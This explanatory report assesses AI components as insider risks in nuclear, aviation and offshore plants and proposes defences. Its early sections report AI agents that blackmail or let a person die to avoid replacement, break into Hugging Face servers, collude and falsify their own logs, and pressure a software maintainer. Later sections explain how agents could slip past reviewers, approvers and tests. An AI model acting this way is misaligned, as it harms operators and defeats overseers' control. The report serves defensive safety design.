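In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments in which it placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. The models had harmless business goals and access to company email. The researchers then threatened a model with replacement or gave the company aims that conflicted with the model's own. Some models leaked documents or resorted to blackmail. In one deliberately extreme scenario, many models cancelled an emergency alert, leaving a fictional executive to die.

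FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* makes clear that the extreme scenarios were fictional. The researchers had also removed most of the harmless options, so the results can't show how often models would do this at work. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* quotes the researchers' more modest conclusion that people should be cautious about giving current models access to sensitive information with little human oversight.

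In the experiments, a Claude model blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs where it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning, but in only about 7% of those where it treated the scenario as a test. This could mean that tests understate the danger, but the researchers didn't assign runs to the two groups at random, so something else about the runs may explain the difference.

**The Hugging Face intrusion.** In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to attack software broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate many of the agents from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned an internal store of software packages into a message board and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI calls these "dangerous actions that no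 human directed".

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were probably no more than about 3.5% of the total. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. This suggests that a plant can't treat its agents as independent once they can exchange messages. It doesn't prove that contact with other agents caused the misbehaviour, because many of the agents had found the board while trying to cheat on impossible tasks.

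The agents' behaviour had several features of a human insider attack:

- **Awareness.** Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The records published in August make this hard to maintain for all of them. Some agents' written reasoning noted that the attack was outside the task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized".
- **Collusion.** Agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.
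- **Concealment.** At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent seemed to run one command but ran another. The falsifications METR found were small trials.

According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would mark their work. They had worked out the answers within hours, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the intrusion could not have improved their results. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online. By either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, unlike most saboteurs. The offshore crews who faked valve tests are probably a closer human comparison than the Doel saboteur, because those crews also wanted to show an inspector a pass rather than cause a disaster.

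The intrusion exposed passwords and some private data, though the models may not have intended harm. OpenAI said that they had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that no undisclosed removal was important to its conclusions. The researchers couldn't run the main model themselves, and they read most of the records using AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also not accurately describe what caused its actions. Martin and Mercer observe that people's explanations of their own behaviour have the same weakness.

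OpenAI also had a warning but, as in the case of Nidal Hasan, it did not reach the people who could act on it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

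**The British tests.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

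The overall figure of 8% hides large differences between the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even these shares can't serve as failure rates. Most of the actions came from one long episode, and some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. However, AISI found that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. It can't yet tell how far the agents treated their targets as real in their reasoning.

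Together, the two incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their authority, deceive people and coordinate without a human telling them to. We can infer little from them about how often this would happen in an industrial plant, because both organisations had asked the agents to break into software and had removed some of the usual safeguards. A plant would normally give an agent a narrower job and fewer tools.

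### What the three industries use and allow

The danger from an AI component depends on what it is allowed to do. If it only gives advice, a person still has to act on it, though a busy person may do so without checking. If it monitors equipment, it can hide a failure by staying silent. If it has direct control, it can cause the failure itself. Most known uses in the three industries are for advice or monitoring:

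| Role | Nuclear | Aviation | Offshore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Searching plant documents | Planning routes | Suggesting drilling settings |
| Monitoring | Detecting early signs of wear in pumps | Predicting when parts will fail | Detecting faults in compressors and turbines |
| Direct control | Mostly research | Mostly experimental aircraft | Some automated drilling within set limits |

**Nuclear.** Staff at the Diablo Canyon plant in California use generative AI to search technical documents. A search error could mislead an engineer but couldn't directly operate a valve. The regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have published shared principles for more ambitious uses, but no joint rules. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that their paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the paper covers how to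 manage AI systems based on their autonomy and the consequences of a failure. On that basis, a document search tool would need much less scrutiny than a program that controls cooling pumps.

An NRC official quoted in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) said that there were few agreed technical standards for AI, and that the existing engineering principles for licensing plants were "a perfect starting point". In October 2024, the NRC published an assessment of where its rules might not fit AI. Some of the gaps come from the assumption that people run the plant. For example, NRC guides describe how to keep a control room safe for its occupants. Nuclear Engineering International suggests that if AI ran the plant without them, the guidance might have to focus on protecting the equipment instead.

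A critic writing for Fierce Network has argued for more than two years that the NRC makes a basic mistake by treating AI as ordinary software. The NRC had maintained that its existing technology-neutral rules were generally sufficient, but the critic thinks its view is now changing. The NRC's position is reasonable for a search tool but harder to defend for an agent, because safety reviews of ordinary software rely on engineers being able to specify in advance what the program will do.

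The NRC is still discussing the subject and announced its seventh AI workshop in September 2026 (NRC, 2026). After an executive order on 29 September, it began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. According to NRC's *Super Intelligence*, both terms refer to the same technologies, so the new name doesn't by itself change what a plant may do.

The IAEA already advises against remote access to critical systems, so an AI agent that runs in a supplier's data centre shouldn't be able to send commands to a reactor's protection system.

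**Aviation.** Airlines use machine learning to predict when parts will need replacing, but no large airliner is publicly known to have a learned model in its certified flight controls. Flight envelope protection is conventional software with limits that engineers set in advance.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI into three levels: assistance to people, teamwork between people and AI, and advanced automation. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two, and only for models that finish learning before they enter service. Testing is more meaningful for these models because the model that flies is the one engineers tested. In November 2025, the agency began consulting on more detailed standards. An AI system that replaced a pilot's judgement would belong to the third level, which the agency left for later guidance.

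Of the three industries, offshore drilling comes closest to giving AI routine direct control. On some rigs, software adjusts how hard the drill bit presses and how fast it turns, within limits the crew sets. Much of this software uses physical models of the well instead of learning from data, so not all of it is AI in the sense used here.

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, relies mainly on its general safety rules, which make companies responsible for any technology they use. In 2023, DNV published a recommended practice for assuring AI systems. DNV is a Norwegian classification society, a company that sets technical standards and checks whether ships and platforms meet them. Following the practice is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. How much harm a faulty drilling program could do therefore depends largely on whether the company has isolated the blowout preventer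 and the emergency shutdown system from it.

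## Which defences carry over to AI components?

Defences that limit what a worker can do carry over to AI components fairly well, but those that depend on what a worker wants or fears carry over badly. A second reviewer or a human approver is often a weaker defence than it appears. The table lists the property that makes each defence work on people and whether an AI component shares it.

| Defence | Why it works on people | Does this hold for an AI component? |
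|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Colleagues make different mistakes and have separate loyalties | Only partly for different models, and hardly at all for copies of one model |
| Human approval | The approver understands the action and has time to check it | Only for a small number of slow decisions |
| Screening | Past and tested behaviour says something about behaviour at work | Partly, because models can often recognise a test |
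| Deterrence | People fear losing their job or their freedom | No clear equivalent, though it still works on the people around the AI |
| Least privilege and separation of duties | Nobody can misuse access they don't have | Yes, if each component has its own account |
| Automatic limits | The machine refuses a harmful command from anyone | Yes, if the component can't change the limit |
| Protected records | The person can't rewrite them | Yes, if a separate system writes them |
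| Withdrawal of access | A cancelled badge opens no doors | Yes, and faster, if staff can work without the component |

### A second AI as reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when their mistakes have nothing to do with the first reviewer's. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of harmful acts. If their misses are independent, both miss the same act 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and p is the chance that one reviewer misses an act, the chance that both miss it is:

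p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ at 0.5, this comes to 5.5%, so the second reviewer removes less than half of the misses instead of nine-tenths.

Several researchers have measured how often language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k reviewers are worth:

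effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine models, the result is about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent reviewers of the same accuracy. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent, although the comparison favours them because the majority view among people also defined the right answers.

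Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's test, pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

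Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern in 130 models. A plant that replaces both of its models with better ones may therefore get fewer mistakes in total but a larger share that both models miss.

The correlation can be higher still. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models that forecast the answers to 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The next table applies these figures to two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful acts:

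| Correlation between misses | Where the figure comes from | Both miss the act |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | Full independence | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | Middle of the range for human forecasters | 2.8% |
| 0.39 | Nine models judging sentences | 4.5% |
| 0.77 | Three models making forecasts | 7.9% |
| 1 | Reviewers with identical blind spots | 10.0% |

Judging sentences is very different from checking a repair plan, so nobody should use these numbers to certify a plant. They also describe honest mistakes rather than deliberate harm. If a model has learned a harmful goal, a copy of it will probably have the same one, and the first model can try to persuade the second through the text it submits for review. This resembles one worker recruiting another, except that the two models have the same weaknesses.

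A model may also judge its own actions too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated actions as safer when the actions seemed to be their own than when no source was given. This is a good reason not to let a model approve its own work.

Giving the reviewer independent facts seems to help more than adding reviewers. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to spot false claims made by changing a number or a name. Without a reference text, all three accepted the same false claim about 3 times as often as independent judges would have when a number was changed, and 18 times as often when a name was changed. When the models had a trusted reference, no false claim was accepted by all three.

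That was a best case, because the references were always correct. When Zhou and Lin used an automatic search to find references, the models still accepted fewer false claims but also rejected more true ones. So in a plant, as with independent inspections, the second model should read the pump's flow meter itself.

### A person who approves the AI's actions

A plant could have a person approve each action instead. This works if the person understands the action, has time to check it and feels free to refuse. But people tend to check a machine less when it is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias.

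In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick described an experiment with a simulated flying task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without it monitored the instruments better. Participants with the aid missed events that it didn't point out, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

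Improving the AI component could make this problem worse. Martin and Mercer suggest that people are more likely to over-trust a language model that rarely makes things up, so a single very damaging falsehood might pass unnoticed. Rare problems are also generally harder to spot. In 2005, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues found that people searching images for a target object missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Approving commands is a different task, but the approver also sees a long run of harmless cases.

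Human approval works less well when there are many actions to review, even if the approver stays alert. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day. Someone who works for eight hours without a break has about 14 seconds for each. If the plant requires approval only for the 20 actions that could affect safety equipment, the person has 24 minutes for each. But the plant then relies on the actions being sorted correctly. An agent that does its own sorting could avoid review by labelling a dangerous action as routine, so an ordinary program with a fixed list of safety equipment should do the sorting instead.

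Some decisions are made too quickly for a person to approve each one. If drilling software changes the pressure on the drill bit every few seconds, the driller can only set limits in advance and stop the software when something looks wrong.

Plants can measure how carefully people check an AI agent's proposals. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see how many the screeners miss. A plant could mix deliberately wrong proposals into the agent's real ones and count how many the approver accepts, as long as the system prevents anyone from carrying them out. The approver would also see bad proposals more often, which should help them stay alert.

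### Screening a model that can recognise a test

Screening works only if behaviour during the checks helps predict behaviour at work. People know when they are being vetted, so employers also look at years of past conduct. An AI component has much less history. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, the journal version of their earlier paper, suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. They also compare a model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, to a CV. Both ideas seem useful, although one version's record may be a poor guide to how the next will behave.

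AI's clearest advantage over people is that engineers can test it more thoroughly. In an afternoon, they can give a model 3,000 chances to falsify a record and observe what it does, resetting it and changing one detail of the situation each time, which no employer could do with a worker.

Still, 3,000 tests without a harmful act show only that the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the rule of thumb used earlier for nuclear attacks. An agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day could still do something harmful about once a day. Engineers would need about 1.1 million such tests to lower that limit to one harmful act a year.

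This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests and which came from real use. Shown one record of each kind, a model would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models in the study.

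Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results show what models can recognise but not how often they notice unprompted. A model could also have hidden its ability by answering wrongly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found the ability in a study of 37 open models, which anyone can download, so it is not limited to the largest companies' products.

A model may recognise a test even if its answers don't show it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. A simple statistical method could use this activity to distinguish test questions from real users' requests better than chance. But when the models took an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised the test.

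The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment in which they edited models' written reasoning. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often the models took covert actions. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits to open models and found at most small effects on their answers. Both results may be right, since the researchers used different models and measured different behaviour. A model that suspects a test might answer a question as it otherwise would, but be more careful about secretly disabling a monitor.

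A model can also learn to behave differently in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The adjustment could become a useful screening tool, but a plant that rents a model usually can't see or change what happens inside it.

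Heidari and colleagues describe an outside organisation that declined to judge whether an advanced model behaved as its developers intended, because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do at work. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean tests are then evidence of how it would behave at work, and the upper limit on its rate of harmful acts rises from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 100. Engineers can reduce this problem by running the component on live plant data for several months without letting its output control anything. Live data contains fewer clues that it is being tested, although the component might still detect that nobody ever acts on its proposals.

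### Deterrence

Deterrence works on people who fear punishment. The IAEA advises plants to make sure workers know that deliberate violations will lead to sanctions. The owner of an AI component can threaten to replace it, but some models in Anthropic's 2025 experiments resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement, so a threat might do more harm than good. Penalising bad behaviour during training may change what a model does, but that is closer to teaching than to deterrence.

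The people around an AI component can still be deterred. Martin and Mercer suggest convincing outsiders that any attempt to insert or manipulate an AI insider would fail and become public. A plant could also make a supplier pay for harm caused by an update the supplier failed to test.

AI could weaken deterrence among the plant's own staff. A technician who wants to disable a pump may feel safer if he can get an agent to propose the action and later blame the software. To prevent this, the plant needs to record who gave the agent its instructions and data, as well as what the agent did.

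### Access, duties and automatic limits

Limits on access work without any assumption about motive. A component that can't reach pump B can't disable it, even if it has been given a hidden instruction or a badly written goal, or an engineer has tampered with the model. However, some ordinary features of software can undermine these limits.

**Shared credentials.** An agent that works through a technician's account has all of the technician's permissions, and the log records the agent's actions under the technician's name. Each agent should have its own account. The account's password or key should expire when the task ends, because some agents in the British tests reused old accounts.

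Separation of duties fails if one copy of a model requests a job and another copy approves it, because in effect the same insider does both. Running many copies also makes rare failures frequent. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks on average, one copy doing 20 tasks a day would do so about once every 500 days, while fifty copies each doing 200 tasks a day would do so about once a day.

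**Updates.** An update can change a component's behaviour while its permissions stay the same, as if a new employee had arrived with the old one's badge. The IAEA asks plants to track changes to their security systems and understand the possible consequences. For an AI component, the plant could refuse automatic updates, record the exact version in use and repeat the tests before installing a new one. However, delaying an update may leave a security flaw unfixed.

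**Suppliers.** The IAEA says that suppliers may want remote access to a computer system throughout its life, and that plants should grant only as much as the risk justifies. If an AI model runs in a supplier's data centre, the supplier's engineers can change its instructions without entering the plant, which makes them insiders too. Running the model on the plant's own computers gives the plant more control, but plant staff then have to maintain a system they may not understand well.

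An AI component can also undo the division of information. If one office keeps a shipment's route and another keeps its date, a search assistant that can read both offices' files may reveal both to anyone who can question it. The assistant should therefore open only the files that the person asking could open. Engineers can also start each session with no memory of the last one, which is an advantage over a transferred employee, who remembers what they learned in the old job.

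Martin and Mercer warn that a component could gain extra permissions by persuading a manager that it can't do its work without them. The claim may be true, which makes the request harder to refuse. A plant can treat each request as a new job application and let the old permissions expire unless someone renews them.

Automatic limits carry over best because they work the same way no matter who sends the command. A valve controller, for example, can reject every setting above a safe pressure. But the AI component must not be able to change the limit, and engineers must have found every way around it. OpenAI's agents found a way around such a limit before the Hugging Face attack. A limit built into the equipment, such as a spring that closes a valve when the power fails, leaves fewer ways around it than a rule in the agent's instructions.

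### Complete records and quick withdrawal

An agent's work can be easier to reconstruct than a person's. A computer can log every file the agent opened and every command it sent, timed to the millisecond. A plant would need cameras everywhere to record a mechanic's work in such detail, and staff would probably object to being filmed.

However, the agent must not write its own record, since some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified theirs. A separate gateway that passes commands to the equipment can log what it sent. The IAEA recommends that the record of who has read sensitive information be protected against modification, and the same protection makes sense for the gateway's log.

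Somebody also has to read the log. If an agent produces 50,000 entries a day, one bad command will be hard to find among the harmless ones. A plant can use another model to search the log, but this brings back the problem of shared blind spots. Simple rules, such as an alarm whenever an agent tries to open a file outside its task, will catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour but don't share the model's weaknesses.

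Withdrawing access is much simpler for software than for people. A nuclear weapons worker can challenge a removal at a hearing, because a mistake can end a career. An operator can suspend an AI component on weak evidence, investigate, and switch it back on an hour later without wronging anyone. Being able to suspend components this easily partly makes up for the weakness of screening, since a false alarm does far less harm.

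Pistillo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and having clear procedures for containing it and revoking its access. The plant should also suspend every copy, since they may all have the same fault, and cancel any accounts the copies created. But managers will be reluctant to suspend the AI component if staff have forgotten how to schedule repairs without it. Regular days without it would keep suspension a realistic option.

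### How far does the comparison with people help?

Pistillo and colleagues think the American government should adapt its existing measures for human insiders to AI models. They propose adversarial tests for each specific use, constant monitoring in service, and controls that still work if a model evades both. They also want the government to check a model's reliability continuously, rather than once at purchase. The nuclear reliability programmes follow the same principle.

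Martin and Mercer argue more cautiously that some concepts from personnel security are useful for AI, but concede that none of the usual checks on job applicants can be applied directly to AI. Research on the "personalities" of models has given patchy results. Martin and Mercer also describe personnel security as an immature discipline with limited evidence for many of its methods, so even adapting those methods perfectly to AI would bring along some practices that nobody has shown to work on people.

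Martin and Mercer recommend having models from several suppliers check one another, and compare this to colleagues who notice when one of them behaves oddly. This would be a strong defence if the models differed as much as colleagues do, but the measurements of shared errors suggest that they often don't. A manager who thinks of nine models as nine colleagues will therefore overestimate the protection several times over.

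Comparing AI components with human insiders is most useful for asking what a component can reach, who can change it and who would notice a harmful act. These questions mean the same for a person and a program. The comparison is least useful for judging character. A plant that asks whether its AI component is loyal may end up relying on a reassuring conversation with it instead of removing the component's access to a second pump.

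### An AI maintenance planner

In a hypothetical plant, pump A cools the reactor and pump B is on standby. A sensor starts B automatically if the flow from A drops, but it has begun to give false signals, so B keeps starting unnecessarily. An AI planner that schedules repairs can propose bypassing the sensor until a technician replaces it. During the bypass, B will start only if an operator starts it by hand.

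The planner may propose the bypass but not approve it. The plant could organise the work like this:

1. The planner reads a copy of the maintenance records and sensor data. Its account can add a proposal to a list but can't send anything to the control system.
2. An ordinary program checks the proposal against a list of forbidden combinations. It rejects the bypass if A is out for repair or overdue for a test. Engineers maintain the list, and the planner can't edit it.
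3. The shift supervisor looks at A's flow and vibration on the control room instruments before reading the planner's reasons, then approves or refuses.
4. A technician with a physical key installs the bypass, which ends automatically after 12 hours.
5. A second technician tests the new sensor by reducing the flow signal and checking that B starts.

The first two steps limit what the planner can do, whatever the reason. The third gives the supervisor evidence that didn't pass through the planner, which should reduce over-reliance. Any later attempt to extend the bypass has to go through the same steps.

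A rough calculation shows how much the supervisor's check matters. Suppose ten of the planner's 2,000 proposals a year are harmful, and the program rejects eight of them. If the supervisor checks the instruments and misses 10% of the remaining harmful proposals, one gets through about every five years. If the supervisor only reads the planner's summary, the planner is in practice making the decision, even though it has no more authority than before. With a miss rate of 60% in that case, more than one harmful proposal gets through every year.

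The planner can also cause harm without proposing a bypass. It might repeatedly postpone A's repair because other jobs look more urgent, or leave a worrying vibration reading out of its summary. An approval step can't catch these omissions, because there is no proposal to review. A separate program should therefore list every overdue test on safety equipment, using dates that the planner can't change.

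The plant could safely give the planner more authority by letting it end a bypass early. If the planner ended one wrongly, pump B might start when nobody needed it, which would cause wear but give the reactor more cooling. The reactor protection system works on the same principle, since it is easy to trigger and hard to stop. The plant would have to make sure that ending a bypass could not endanger a technician working on the pump.

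A human insider could still use the planner as cover. A technician might enter false readings that make the sensor look faulty, wait for the planner to propose the bypass and then damage A. Every later step might look normal, because the planner's proposal would be correct given the false data. The best chance of catching this is to have someone else test the old sensor after its removal and, if it works perfectly, to find out who reported the fault.
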